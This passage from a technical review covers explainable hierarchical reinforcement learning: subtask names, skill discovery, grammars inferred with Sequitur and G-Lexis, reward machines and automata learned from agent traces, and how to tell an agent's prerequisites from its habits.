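π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in state s, q is the discounted reward that followed, and c(s) is the critic's estimate of that reward. The sum covers the steps on which b was in control, α sets the size of the update, and D is the amount of experience in the batch. Tasks share the networks, but each task has its own critic because the same state, such as one in which the agent holds wood, may be worth more in one task than in another. When the researchers replaced the critic with a single constant, the agent reached less than half the full version's performance after 3 million episodes.

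Training starts with the shortest sketches. Once the agent averages a reward of 0.8 out of 1 on all the current tasks, the program adds sketches one subtask longer. Without this kind of help, an agent that starts by acting at random would almost never complete a task of four or five subtasks, so it would have almost no reward to learn from.

The trained agent completed 89% of the crafting tasks. A single network that received the whole sketch as input completed 49%, and separate networks for each task completed 44%. Option-critic, a method that discovers its own options without sketches, completed 47%.

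The researchers also held back two tasks, each four subtasks long. Given the sketches for these tasks, the agent completed them 77% of the time without further training. In another test, it received no sketches and had to find a useful sequence of subtask names by trial and error. It reached 76%, compared with 42% for option-critic.

This last test, without sketches, matters most for explanation because the agent found the order of the subtasks itself and did almost as well. In the main experiment, the explanation "it gets wood so that it can use the toolshed" only repeats what a person wrote in the sketch. The test covered only two tasks, but it suggests that a person may not need to supply the order once each name stands for a dependable behaviour.

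Nothing in the training checks whether a behaviour fits its name. The "get wood" network could stop just before it reached the wood, the next network could pick the wood up, and the agent would earn the same reward. But this would probably fail in new combinations, because the next network might not have learned to pick up wood. The 77% success rate is therefore indirect evidence that most of the networks do what their names suggest, which is how Andreas and colleagues interpret it.

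### Dot-to-Dot: subgoals without names

*Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) lets the agent choose its own subgoals. In one task, a simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a table to a red dot. The high-level policy chooses a point on the way, shown as a green dot, and the low-level policy tries to push the cube there. The last subgoal is always the red dot.

Early in training, the subgoals are random points near the cube, because nearby points are easier to reach. A learned policy gradually takes over choosing the subgoals. Both levels use hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where the cube ended up as if it had been the goal, so the agent learns something even from a failed attempt.

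The agent could have chosen points in the air or inside the table, but after training it chose points on the tabletop, roughly halfway between the cube and the goal. It was slightly slower to learn to push than an agent that used the replay technique without subgoals, and slightly faster to learn a harder task, picking the cube up.

To show how the agent chooses subgoals, Beyret and colleagues divided the tabletop into a grid. They computed the high-level policy's expected reward for choosing each position as the next subgoal and plotted the results as a heatmap. Early in training, the values were nearly equal. By the end, a clear area of high value had formed midway between the cube and the goal.

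This heatmap shows the value of each position where the cube could go next. The agent chooses the position with the highest value, so the heatmap shows what determines the choice and how close the other positions were in value. A saliency map instead marks the pixels that influenced a choice.

The heatmap doesn't explain why the cube should go to the middle of the table. The midpoint isn't a prerequisite, since the cube could take another route. The display works best when the subgoals fit on a flat picture, and the researchers chose pushing for their heatmaps because the task is almost two-dimensional. In another task, a simulated hand turns a cube in its fingers, and the subgoals are orientations, which the researchers admit are harder to interpret. In the episode they show, the hand misses its first subgoal but still reaches the final orientation, so a subgoal can be useful even when the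 agent doesn't achieve it. They didn't test whether people understood either display.

The agent learned where to put the subgoal, but people still decided that it would be a position or orientation of the cube and that the table tasks would have only one intermediate subgoal.

### Finding skills in recorded behaviour

Unsupervised skill discovery looks for reusable behaviours without a list of subtasks. As Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, many methods let the agent explore and encourage it to develop skills that lead to recognisably different states. This requires a lot of practice, which can be expensive with a real robot. Their method, LOKI, instead finds skills in existing recordings.

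They used 71 recordings, each showing a simulated robot arm completing one of three kitchen tasks. Each task has four parts. In one task, the arm opens a microwave, moves a kettle, turns on a light and opens a hinged cabinet. Each recording has a single label that identifies the task, but nothing marks where one part ends and the next begins.

LOKI first looks for the difference between parts that several tasks share and parts that belong to only one. A neural network converts each step of a recording into a vector z and compares it with a set of learned reference vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which the task labels help to shape. The nearer z is to a reference vector, the higher the probability that LOKI assigns to it:

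p(k) ∝ exp(−‖z − eₖ‖²)

It then calculates the entropy, −Σ p(k) log p(k), which is low when one reference vector has almost all the probability and high when the probability is evenly spread. With three reference vectors, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.11, while three equal probabilities give about 1.10. Moving the kettle produces low entropy because it belongs to only one of the three tasks, while opening the microwave produces high entropy because it belongs to all three. A sharp change in entropy therefore suggests a boundary between skills.

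A second stage divides the segments further. Another network learns to reconstruct short stretches of movement, and a sudden rise in its error suggests that a different movement has begun. A clustering algorithm then merges similar neighbouring segments. Finally, LOKI selects one typical sequence of skills for each task and makes every recording of that task conform to it. The finished agent always follows this sequence. A grammar learned from such an agent would contain little information about alternative orders, because LOKI has already removed them.

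Zhu and colleagues also trained a program to recognise when a skill has ended. It was 93.7% accurate, with a margin of four steps around each true boundary. This suggests the boundaries fall at recognisable moments. But most steps are not near a boundary, so a program could miss some endings and still score highly.

LOKI's average error in predicting the next step was 6.9, compared with 10.6 and 12.9 for two earlier discovery methods. A flat policy that imitated the recordings without dividing them into skills did much better, with an error of 2.1. The abstract mentions high success rates, but the paper doesn't report success rates for the tasks.

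The researchers describe the discovered skills as consistent with human intuition. Their evidence is that the skills match parts of the task that people had already named, and that similar movements are close together in the model. For example, opening the microwave is near opening the hinged cabinet because both involve a rotating arm movement. The researchers didn't ask anyone to interpret the skills. A cook might instead group the kettle with the burner because they are useful together. An enabling explanation depends on which skills are useful together, and similar movements are poor evidence of that.

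People's choice of tasks also affects what LOKI finds. Moving the kettle looks distinctive only because it occurs in just one of the three tasks. If nobody had already named the parts, LOKI would output numbered skills that someone would have to watch and describe.

In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) have a robot learn what they call behaviour modes as part of its policy. The robot compresses its sensor readings into a vector z, computes a mode m from z, and then chooses an action from z, m and information about its own state. For the first 20% of training, the robot closely imitates demonstrations. The weight on imitation then falls from 10 to 0.01 so that the modes can develop more freely.

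Qin and Zhao call the modes semantically meaningful. But the robot computes m from z alone, so m gives the action network no new information, and the network could learn to ignore it. The block-stacking agent's base policy, however, needs its instruction, because the image doesn't show whether to look for a red block or a blue one.

### Asking a language model for subtasks and names

A large language model, a program trained to predict text, can propose subtasks in ordinary words. According to Klissarov and colleagues, language descriptions are now the most common way to define skills in agents built on these models. In the simplest design, the language model writes a description of the goal and then chooses actions to reach it. The skill ends when the model finishes its output, so nobody has to write an end condition. But any skill may start in any state, so the definition again includes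 no prerequisites.

*HiPER* (2026) describes a more structured agent that somewhat resembles the block-stacking agent. It is a language model prompted to write, in a fixed format, whether to switch subgoals, what the subgoal is and what action to take. Training evaluates each decision separately. The subgoals can be any text, so the vocabulary is almost unlimited. However, the same model writes both the subgoal and the action, so a sensible subgoal could accompany a largely unrelated action.

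In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) use a language model to propose subgoals and to write the function that rewards progress towards them. In one of their tasks, DoorKey, an agent in a grid of squares has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The language model generates several lists of subgoals, the researchers train an agent with each one, and they keep the list that gives the highest average reward. They chose "pick up key", "open door", "reach goal" over a longer list that added "navigate to key" and "navigate to door".

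This is a sensible way to choose subtasks for learning, but it may not give the best list for explanation. If someone asks why the agent is crossing the room, "navigate to key" is a more precise answer than "pick up key". The extra subgoal makes the behaviour easier to describe, even though it slows learning.

At each training step, a vision-language model compares the image of the game with the text of each subgoal and selects the best match as the label for the current subgoal. The label affects the agent's reward and policy, but it depends only on how the game looks. If the agent stands next to the key and is about to walk past it, the label may still be "pick up key".

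*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to name skills the agent has already discovered. In its office example, people describe the state with four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. The agent explores until one of these facts changes, and the change defines a new skill. If the agent goes from having coffee to having delivered it, the language model names the skill "act(coffee, office)".

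The language model has very little freedom in naming options. Its prompt explains the four facts and allows three labels for the start of an option and three for the end, so only nine names are possible. None of them would accurately describe a trip that delivered both coffee and mail. The agent also can't discover an option that leaves all four facts unchanged, such as going around a plant.

Yao and colleagues keep a named skill only if its success rate is high enough. A reliable skill with the wrong name would pass this test, and the agent might later reuse it for the wrong purpose.

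These methods aim mainly to improve learning. Yao and colleagues emphasise data efficiency, obedience to constraints and transfer to new tasks, while Shoaeinaeini and Harrison emphasise faster and more reliable learning. None of these results measures how often a skill's name fits the agent's behaviour. Researchers could test this by having people watch episodes without the labels, choose the best name for each stretch, and then counting how often those choices match the labels. Part of this could be automated in DoorKey, since the game records when the agent picks up the key and opens the door.

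Accuracy matters more for an enabling explanation than for a single label, because the explanation names at least two subtasks. If each name were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, two names would both be right only 81% of the time.

### Readable names or skills that fit

With a fixed vocabulary, people know what the words mean before training begins, and they can check whether the agent does what it announces. The game's code contains a test for "Get blue", so anyone can count how often the agent announces "Get blue" and then gets a blue block. Defining the subtasks can also take little work. Andreas and colleagues point out that non-experts can write sketches, and that sketches require no changes to the game or its rewards.

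The main disadvantage is that the agent can't give a reason that its vocabulary doesn't cover. In another of Andreas and colleagues' experiments, set in a maze, the sketches contain only directions between rooms, such as "up, right, up". Some doors are locked, so the agent must first find a key. Suppose the door is above the agent and the key is to its left. The agent walks left while its current subtask is "up". It needs the key to open the door, but it can't give this explanation because it has no word for fetching a key.

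A discovery method might identify fetching the key as a separate skill, and it might also reveal habits that the designer would not have thought to name, such as circling a room before every door. A fixed vocabulary would label that habit only as part of "up". Discovery is also attractive when nobody knows how a task naturally divides. The simulated hand in Dot-to-Dot has 20 controls, and few people could list the subtasks of turning a cube with it.

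The better choice depends partly on who needs the explanation. Someone cooking with the agent needs familiar words immediately, while an engineer looking for faults has time to watch a numbered skill and work out what it does.

There is currently a stronger case for using subtasks defined by people in enabling explanations, that is, explanations of how one subtask makes another possible. These explanations require knowing when the first subtask is complete, and a written end condition specifies this. The discovery methods also still rely on people for much of the meaning, through the named parts of the kitchen tasks or the four facts about the office. A sensible compromise would be to start with people's list of subtasks and use discovery for behaviour that the list doesn't describe well.

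### Signs of a bad vocabulary

If many steps in the agent's records have no useful name, that is one sign that the list of subtasks needs revising. In the block-stacking agent, these are the steps on which the switch bypasses the base policy and chooses a primitive action. In the Overcooked agent, they are the steps labelled "unknown". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues left "unknown" out of the lower level's training because it has no defined goal, so the label gives little idea of what the agent will do.

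Some unnamed steps are unavoidable, such as the "pick up" that the block-stacking agent uses to complete "Get blue". A long series of unnamed actions that recurs in many episodes is more worrying, because it suggests that the agent has a regular behaviour that is missing from the list.

Another sign is that the agent often calls a subtask without finishing it. Researchers can measure this by dividing completions by calls. A low ratio may mean that the end condition is wrong or the subtask is too large, but it may also mean that the agent is bad at the subtask or that the skill ran out of time, as with the block-stacking agent's repeated "Find".

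The Overcooked agent may abandon a subtask because its higher level chooses a subtask again at every step. One participant in Fernandes and Sardinha's study noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and then doing another. Yet Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that choosing at every step improved both learning and performance. Making the agent finish each subtask might therefore make the subtask names more dependable but the agent worse at cooking.

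A name may also cover several behaviours. In the crafting game, the sketch for shears is "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use workbench". The agent uses the workbench first to make a stick and later to make the shears. An enabling explanation built from these names could be "it uses the workbench so that it can use the workbench". Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the states in which a subtask ends. If "use workbench" sometimes ends with a stick and sometimes with shears, it should probably be two subtasks.

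With more precise names, however, the agent gets fewer examples of each subtask, and the table of which subtasks follow which grows quickly. Doubling the block-stacking agent's 18 base tasks, for example, would quadruple the possible transitions in its grammar, and the agent would need many more successful episodes to estimate them well.

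## Learning a grammar of behaviour from sequences of actions

Once an agent's subtasks have names, each episode can be written as a string of symbols, such as "Find, Get, Find, Put". A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings, and several algorithms can infer one from examples. The block-stacking agent's stochastic temporal grammar (STG) is named after formal grammars, but it records only which choice tends to follow which. Other learned grammars can represent routines that contain other routines, and learned automata can represent what the agent has already achieved.

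### Symbols, rules and parse trees

A formal grammar has terminals, which are the symbols in the finished string, and non-terminals, which are placeholders for longer stretches. Its production rules state what may replace each non-terminal, beginning from a start symbol. Here is a small hand-written grammar for stacking one block on another, in which F stands for "Find", G for "Get" and P for "Put":

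- Stack → Fetch Place
- Fetch → F G
- Place → F P

The start symbol "Stack" becomes "Fetch Place", then "F G Place", and finally "F G F P". A parse tree is a diagram of these replacements, with "Stack" at the top, "Fetch" and "Place" below it, and the four subtasks at the bottom. The tree helps with explanation because it shows that the first "Find" is part of fetching a block and the second is part of placing it.

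A grammar is context-free if every rule replaces a single non-terminal, whatever surrounds it. A rule may also contain its own non-terminal, which allows unlimited nesting. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must find treasure in a maze and retrace its path to the exit:

- S → Path x
- Path → u Path d | d Path u | l Path r | r Path l | t

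The letters u, d, l and r stand for moves up, down, left and right, t is the treasure, x is the exit, and the vertical bars separate alternatives. If the agent goes up, up and left to the treasure, it must come back right, down and down. It must undo each step in reverse order, so it has to remember its whole path.

The STG is much weaker because it is only a first-order Markov chain, in which each choice depends only on the previous one. The video studies that inspired it, by Si and colleagues (2011) and Pirsiavash and Ramanan (2014), used stochastic grammars. In *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior*, Stout, Chaminade and colleagues (2021) place simple Markov chains among the regular grammars, the least powerful class in the standard hierarchy, and note that they cannot link distant items.

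A Markov chain can miss the structure of even a short routine. Suppose an agent stacks two blocks using the actions "Find" (F), "Get" (G) and "Put" (P), and its record reads F G F P F G F P. "Get" and "Put" each follow "Find" twice, so a chain fitted to this record gives each a probability of one half after "Find". An eight-action sequence generated by the chain, starting with "Find", would match the record only one time in 16. The chain could also produce F G F G F G, in which the agent keeps getting blocks and never puts one down. It also cannot keep track of how many blocks the agent has stacked.

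### Sequitur by hand

Sequitur is an algorithm that finds repeated phrases in a sequence and turns them into rules. Nevill-Manning and Witten (1997), in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, define it by two constraints:

- **Digram uniqueness:** no pair of adjacent symbols appears more than once in the grammar. When a pair repeats, Sequitur replaces both copies with a non-terminal.
- **Rule utility:** every non-terminal appears at least twice. When one appears only once, Sequitur deletes its rule and puts the contents back where the non-terminal stood.

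Sequitur reads the record F G F P F G F P from left to right. S stands for the whole sequence so far.

| Symbols read | Resulting grammar | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| F G F P F | S → F G F P F | No pair repeats |
| then G | S → A F P A; A → F G | "F G" repeats and becomes A |
| then F | S → B P B; B → F G F | "A F" repeats and becomes B; A now appears only once, so Sequitur deletes it |
| then P | S → C C; C → F G F P | "B P" repeats and becomes C; B now appears only once, so Sequitur deletes it |

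The final grammar describes the episode as a four-step routine carried out twice. Unlike the Markov chain, it keeps the two searches distinct, because "Find" appears at two fixed places in the routine.

It has no counterpart to "Fetch" and "Place", however. In this record, "Find, Get" is always followed immediately by "Find, Put", so a separate rule for each half would make the description longer. A person divides the routine because the halves have different purposes, but those purposes don't affect compression.

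Sequitur can also add a level of structure that doesn't correspond to anything in the task. If the agent stacks four blocks, the result is S → D D, with D → C C, which groups the repetitions in pairs even though the task has no pairs. Nevill-Manning and Witten also show that two different grammars for the same sequence can both satisfy the constraints, and they accept either. When they ran Sequitur on the English Bible, it split "beginning" into "begin" and "ning", which is close to how a linguist would divide the word, but not identical.

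They caution that the output is "not strictly a grammar", because its rules generate only the original sequence. For example, the rule S → C C cannot produce an episode with three stacks. The output also contains no probabilities, so it summarises what the agent did without predicting what the agent will do next.

### Two ways to choose better rules

Sequitur makes a rule as soon as a pair appears twice, which may happen by chance. Stout and colleagues met this problem when they analysed 17 sessions of people making stone tools, recorded as sequences of seven kinds of action. Their variant, k-Sequitur, makes a rule only when a pair has occurred k times. Ordinary Sequitur is the case k = 2. With k = 3, the record F G F P F G F P would produce no rules, because no pair occurs three times. A higher k excludes more chance repetitions but needs more data to find a real routine.

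G-Lexis instead considers the whole sequence before it chooses a rule. Siyari, Dilkina and Dovrolis (2016), in *Lexis*, look for the hierarchy that builds a set of strings with the least joining of parts. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, so G-Lexis repeatedly takes the phrase with the largest saving:

saving = (number of repeats − 1) × (length of phrase − 1)

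In the block-stacking record, "F G F P" occurs twice and has four symbols, so it saves 1 × 3 = 3. "F G F" saves 2 and "F G" saves 1. G-Lexis therefore chooses the four-symbol routine first and reaches the same result as Sequitur. On longer sequences the two can differ, because Sequitur commits to rules before processing the whole sequence.

### Action Grammars

Lange and Faisal (2019), in *Semantic RL with Action Grammars*, use these algorithms to give an agent new actions. They treat an episode as a sentence in which each primitive action is a word. The method works as follows:

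1. Run the current policy and record its primitive actions.
2. Infer a context-free grammar from the record.
3. Flatten each rule by expanding its non-terminals until only primitive actions remain. The result is a macro-action, a fixed sequence that the agent carries out from start to finish.
4. Add the macro-actions to the agent's set of available actions.
5. Continue training, so that the agent learns how much each action and macro-action is worth in each state.
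6. Repeat with the improved policy, replacing the old macro-actions with new ones.

The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates the discounted reward, Q, that follows each choice in each state. For a macro-action m that takes τ steps from state s to state s′, the update is

Q(s, m) ← (1 − α) Q(s, m) + α (r + γ^τ max Q(s′, m′))

Here r is the discounted reward earned along the way, α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over everything the agent could choose next. In a game where only the final move earns a reward, ordinary Q-learning passes information about that reward back one move per update, while a six-step macro-action passes it back six. With γ = 0.95, a state worth 1 contributes 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, to the value of a choice made six moves earlier.

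Lange and Faisal tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three poles, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With five disks, there are 243 arrangements and the shortest solution takes 31 moves. With six, there are 729 arrangements and the shortest solution takes 63 moves. They trained agents for 300,000 iterations on the five-disk puzzle and 7 million on the six-disk puzzle, and repeated each experiment five times.

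Macro-actions from a single optimal solution made learning much faster and more consistent. Macro-actions from the four-disk puzzle also helped an agent learn the six-disk puzzle. In the six-disk comparison, G-Lexis worked best, with fewer and longer macro-actions than Sequitur. But these agents had considerable help, since their macro-actions came from a solution they hadn't found themselves.

The other test was a grid in which the agent collects food while avoiding poisonous items and moving blocks. The researchers ran Sequitur on one episode from a fully trained agent and kept the two or four most used macro-actions, which again sped up early learning. Two macro-actions from an agent trained for only 25 or 75 episodes also helped, so the macro-actions need not come from an expert.

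In the version closest to the full loop, the agent learned macro-actions from its own behaviour. The grid agent inferred a new grammar every 500 updates and kept the top two rules. The Hanoi agent kept the top five, after a warm-up of 5,000 iterations. Lange and Faisal call the results competitive with standard methods, a weaker claim than they make for expert macro-actions. They add that the results depended heavily on how often the agent updated its grammar and on settings such as k.

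### What a rule found by compression explains

Lange and Faisal call the resulting parse trees easy to interpret. Their evidence is one macro-action from the five-disk puzzle, "bafbcd", in which each letter is a move from one particular pole to another. They point out that "baf" moves two disks onto the spare pole, and "bc" moves a third disk to the target pole and one disk back to the starting pole. They take this as a sign that the grammar has captured the puzzle's recursive nature.

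However, the macro-action "bafbcd" contains only the first six of the seven moves needed to move a stack of three disks. The next three moves in the 31-move solution are "b", "a" and "f", which Sequitur groups together because "baf" is already a rule. Here, "b" completes the stack of three, "a" moves the fourth disk, and "f" starts taking the stack apart again. The same rule therefore has two different uses in one solution, and the name "move two disks to the spare pole" would fit only the first.

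A compressed rule is good evidence that certain actions recur together, but it doesn't show that one step enables another, and a person or another program has to name it. In C → F G F P, the agent must get a block before it can put it down. But if the agent habitually turned left and then right before every "Get", Sequitur would produce a rule for that too, and the grammar would not distinguish the habit from the requirement.

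Siyari and colleagues call an inferred hierarchy a "plausible hypothesis" about how a sequence came about if there is reason to think that the process that produced it minimised the same quantities as the inference method. A neural network trained for reward is not generally trained to minimise these quantities. Stout and colleagues add that a context-free grammar can describe sequences with no real nesting, so fitting one successfully does not show that the behaviour required it.

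Liu (2026) had a similar problem when trying to audit trained agents in *Auditability Is Not One Property*. Describing their behaviour by grammar-based compression lost information, so Liu switched to rules of the form "in this condition, take this action". Liu argues that even exact compression of a record would not explain the policy behind it. Independently trained agents had substantially overlapping rules but chose the same action in only 51.4% of new states, no better than chance, so similar rules are weak evidence that two agents will behave alike.

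Using subtasks as the terminals would make the rules easier to read. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a similar method, which runs Sequitur on sequences of discovered skills. In the resulting tree, the root is the whole episode, the leaves are skills, and the nodes between them are recurring routines. If the leaves were the block-stacking agent's instructions, a listener could understand each one immediately, but not the purpose of the routines.

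### States that record what the agent has achieved

A finite automaton has a limited number of states and rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. A reward machine is an automaton that also specifies the reward for each change of state. Its states are separate from those of the game and record progress through the task.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, use the example of an agent that must collect coffee and mail, in either order, before it goes to the office. The reward machine has five states:

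| State | What the agent has achieved | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Nothing | Coffee → u₁; mail → u₂ |
| u₁ | Has coffee | Mail → u₃ |
| u₂ | Has mail | Coffee → u₃ |
| u₃ | Has both | Office → u₄, with a reward of 1 |
| u₄ | Task complete | None |

The machine's state records that the agent has collected the coffee, however long ago, which the STG cannot do. In the block-stacking task, an automaton could similarly have one state for searching with empty hands and another for searching while holding a block.

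This is closer to an enabling explanation than a compressed rule is. The machine shows that the office produces a reward only after both errands, so someone could say that the agent fetches the mail because going to the office without it earns nothing. The mail is needed only for the reward, though, since the agent can physically walk into the office empty-handed at any time.

An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot handle the maze task when the path can be arbitrarily long. Varricchione and colleagues solve this by adding a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. The agent stores each step on the way to the treasure and then reads the steps back in reverse.

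### Learning the machine from episodes

People can write a reward machine by hand, but several methods learn one from traces, the sequences of events in the agent's episodes. Han and colleagues point out that learning an exact automaton this way is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the agent has explored too little, the learned automaton may be incomplete or wrong. *FORM* (2025) notes that learning soon becomes infeasible as the number of states and observable events grows.

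A skilled agent can provide particularly poor data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that an agent which already follows a reward machine mostly produces near-optimal traces along a few paths. If it always gets coffee first, its traces contain no evidence that getting mail first would also work. The paper's method adds traces generated from the existing machine to make the examples more varied.

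Han and colleagues use a hierarchical policy instead of learning an automaton. At every step, the high-level policy receives the game's current state and the ordered list of subtasks achieved so far. During training, this policy learns from the subtasks the agent actually achieved. If the agent sets out for the office and picks up coffee on the way, training treats coffee as the chosen subtask, so the agent can learn that the coffee mattered.

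The researchers compared this agent with six other learning methods on eight tasks, with 20 runs each. It learned faster than the others on every task except the simplest, fetching coffee, where a method that learns a reward machine did better. The agent performed worse when they removed the list of achieved subtasks from the high-level policy's input.

To explain its behaviour, the agent stores every sequence of achieved subtasks in a tree, along with the rewards that followed. An explanation gives the subtasks the agent has achieved, the one it is pursuing, and the ones it expects to pursue next. For example, if the agent starts near the coffee, the explanation is that it has achieved nothing yet, is getting coffee, and will then get mail and go to the office. If it starts near the mail, mail comes first in the explanation. The reward machine contains both orders but can't show which one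 the agent will follow from a given position, or which is shorter.

The three parts differ in how closely they are tied to the agent. The achieved subtasks come from its record, and the current subtask is an input to its low-level policy. The plan, however, comes from searching the tree for the shortest recorded route to a reward. The high-level policy is not involved in that search and may choose differently. The explanation also gives no reason why mail comes after coffee.

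Han and colleagues acknowledge that people still supply the labels that identify coffee, mail and the office. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that learns a reward machine for small grid worlds from the game's states and the agent's policy, without labels or observed rewards. Because nobody has named the events, a person has to work out what each state of the machine means. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also shows that an agent's policy can narrow down the reward machine only to a class of equivalent machines.

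### Automata for agents built on language models

The newest work of this kind concerns agents that use large language models to write software, search websites or serve customers. Their traces run to tens or hundreds of steps, and a learned automaton can compress many traces into one diagram.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build such diagrams for 12 public datasets. They label each step with an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and merge all points in the traces that follow the same activity into one state. The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states, one for each activity plus a starting state. Each state depends only on the last step, as in the STG, so the block-stacking agent's two searches would be merged. The machines are built from failed runs as well as successful ones, unlike the STG.

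The machines are useful for monitoring, since information about how a run moves through the states predicted failure with a score of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers also found that one machine, built from the traces of four different language models doing customer service, could reproduce the sequences of all four. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure more than the model does. The test is lenient because it checks only which activities can follow each other, not how often they do. Still, a diagram that fits four different agents may mainly describe their shared environment and so explain little about the agents themselves.

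In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm called Alergia, which merges two points in the traces only if what follows them is statistically similar. Given enough episodes, it would keep the two searches apart, because "Get" follows one and "Put" follows the other. The researchers applied it to an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain administrator access. A language model first sorted the agent's commands and the computer's replies into categories, so people did not have to write the vocabulary. Alergia then learned a separate state machine for each of 12 computers, from 20 runs on each.

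To turn a machine into an explanation, the researchers kept only the paths that led to success and removed the loops. On one computer, this reduced 57 states to 7 and showed that the crucial step was reading the record of earlier commands. Another method merges groups of states that lead back to one another. It reduced a different machine from 41 states to 7, but one of the merged groups contained a file that was important to the agent's success, which shows that a shorter explanation can hide a step the listener needs.

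Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the machines do not capture everything about an agent's behaviour. On one computer, the agent found a weakness that it could exploit immediately, but it did so in only 30% of cases and otherwise explored further first. The machine shows this inefficiency, but the researchers say they do not know exactly why the agent takes the extra steps. They plan to study whether people can understand and use the machines.

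## Telling a prerequisite from a habit

A table, grammar or automaton that summarises an agent's behaviour includes both the steps the agent needed and steps it could have left out, such as the security-testing agent's extra exploration. An enabling explanation has to separate the two. The explanation "It did A because it must do A before B" is false if the agent could have gone straight to B.

### The lamp and the block

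Suppose the block-stacking agent has another subtask, "Light", which means switching on a lamp by the door. "Get" here means only picking up a block within reach. The agent starts across the room from the block with the lamp off, and every successful episode begins "Light, Find, Get". The lamp makes no difference, because the agent sees equally well in the dark and the game lets it pick up the block with the lamp off.

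The stochastic temporal grammar (STG) learned from these episodes gives "Find" a probability of 1 after "Light", and "Get" a probability of 1 after "Find". The two probabilities are the same even though being at the block is a prerequisite for getting it, while lighting the lamp is only a habit.

To tell a prerequisite from a habit, we need to know which earlier subtasks are complete and whether "Get" is eligible, meaning that its prerequisites now hold.

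| At the block | Lamp on | "Get" eligible | Occurs in successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes, at the start |
| No | Yes | No | Yes, after "Light" |
| Yes | No | Yes | Never |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after "Find" |

Two rules fit the three rows that occur. The first requires the agent to be at the block, and the second also requires the lamp to be on. They disagree only about the table's third row, which never occurs. A thousand more episodes of the same kind would repeat the same three rows without showing which rule is right.

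The log of choices behind the STG contains even less information, because it has no column for eligibility. The agent tries to get the block only in the last row, where it succeeds. This shows that the two conditions together are enough, but "Get" might require both, either one or neither.

An agent may keep a habit like this for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.95, a success that comes one decision later is worth only 5% less, so the agent has little incentive to drop "Light". The STG can also strengthen the habit through its feedback loop. Suppose "Light" comes first by chance in 6 of the first 10 successes and "Find" in the other 4, and the instruction policy also gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling raises the agent's probability of starting with "Light" to about 0.69. The next successes will then probably contain "Light"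 more often, so a coincidence can eventually produce a transition probability near 1.

### What successes alone can establish

Researchers in automated planning have long worked on a similar problem. They describe each action by its effects and its preconditions, which correspond to prerequisites, and try to infer both from recorded runs. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) makes the lamp argument in general terms. An action's preconditions must be among the conditions that held every time before it, but the records can't show which of those conditions are preconditions, or whether any are.

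The algorithm in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) uses the longest list by design. It first assumes that an action requires every possible condition, then deletes a condition when a record shows the action working without it. Plans based on this list are reliable because they never depend on an untested shortcut. In the lamp example, however, the algorithm would never delete "lamp on". This is sensible for a robot that must not fail, but it makes for bad explanations because every habit the agent never broke is listed as a prerequisite.

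*SkillWrapper* (2025) uses a similar rule for robot skills, taking as preconditions whatever held at the start of every successful use. It assumes that a skill needs all its preconditions together, so it handles alternatives badly. Suppose either a red key or a blue key opens a box, and the agent has only the red key in some successes and only the blue key in others. Neither key was present every time, so a rule of this kind would drop both and miss that the agent needs one of them.

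No cautious method can learn certain conditions from successful actions alone. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) gives the example of x ≤ y, which requires one quantity to be no larger than another.

Evidence of what is impossible helps a great deal. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) presents a method that learns preconditions from images. When the researchers removed its negative evidence, the learned model allowed far more combinations of state and action that were absent from the data. The number rose from 9 to 6,864 in one version of the DinnerTable domain and from 13 to 6,893 in another, and planning became much worse.

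But this negative evidence consists of combinations missing from the data, which the method treats as impossible. If an agent never gets the block in the dark, that combination is missing too, and the method would learn the lamp as a precondition. The assumption is reasonable only when the data cover nearly everything the environment permits.

Recent planners also use graphs that mainly show order. In *GraphThink* (2026), an arrow between two household subtasks means that the second can follow the first. A language model writes down what each subtask requires and what it changes, and the program adds an arrow when the first subtask's changes satisfy the second's requirements. This helps planning by excluding impossible sequences. But "Find" can follow "Light" without needing it, so an arrow alone doesn't justify the explanation that one subtask enables the other.

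### Subtask graph inference

The method in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* collects the evidence the STG lacks. At each step, the environment gives the agent two lists of zeros and ones. The completion vector, x, has a 1 for each completed subtask, and the eligibility vector, e, has a 1 for each subtask the agent could carry out now. If the entries are ordered "Light", "Find", "Get", the missing row of the lamp table has x = (0, 1, 0), and the third entry of e is 1.

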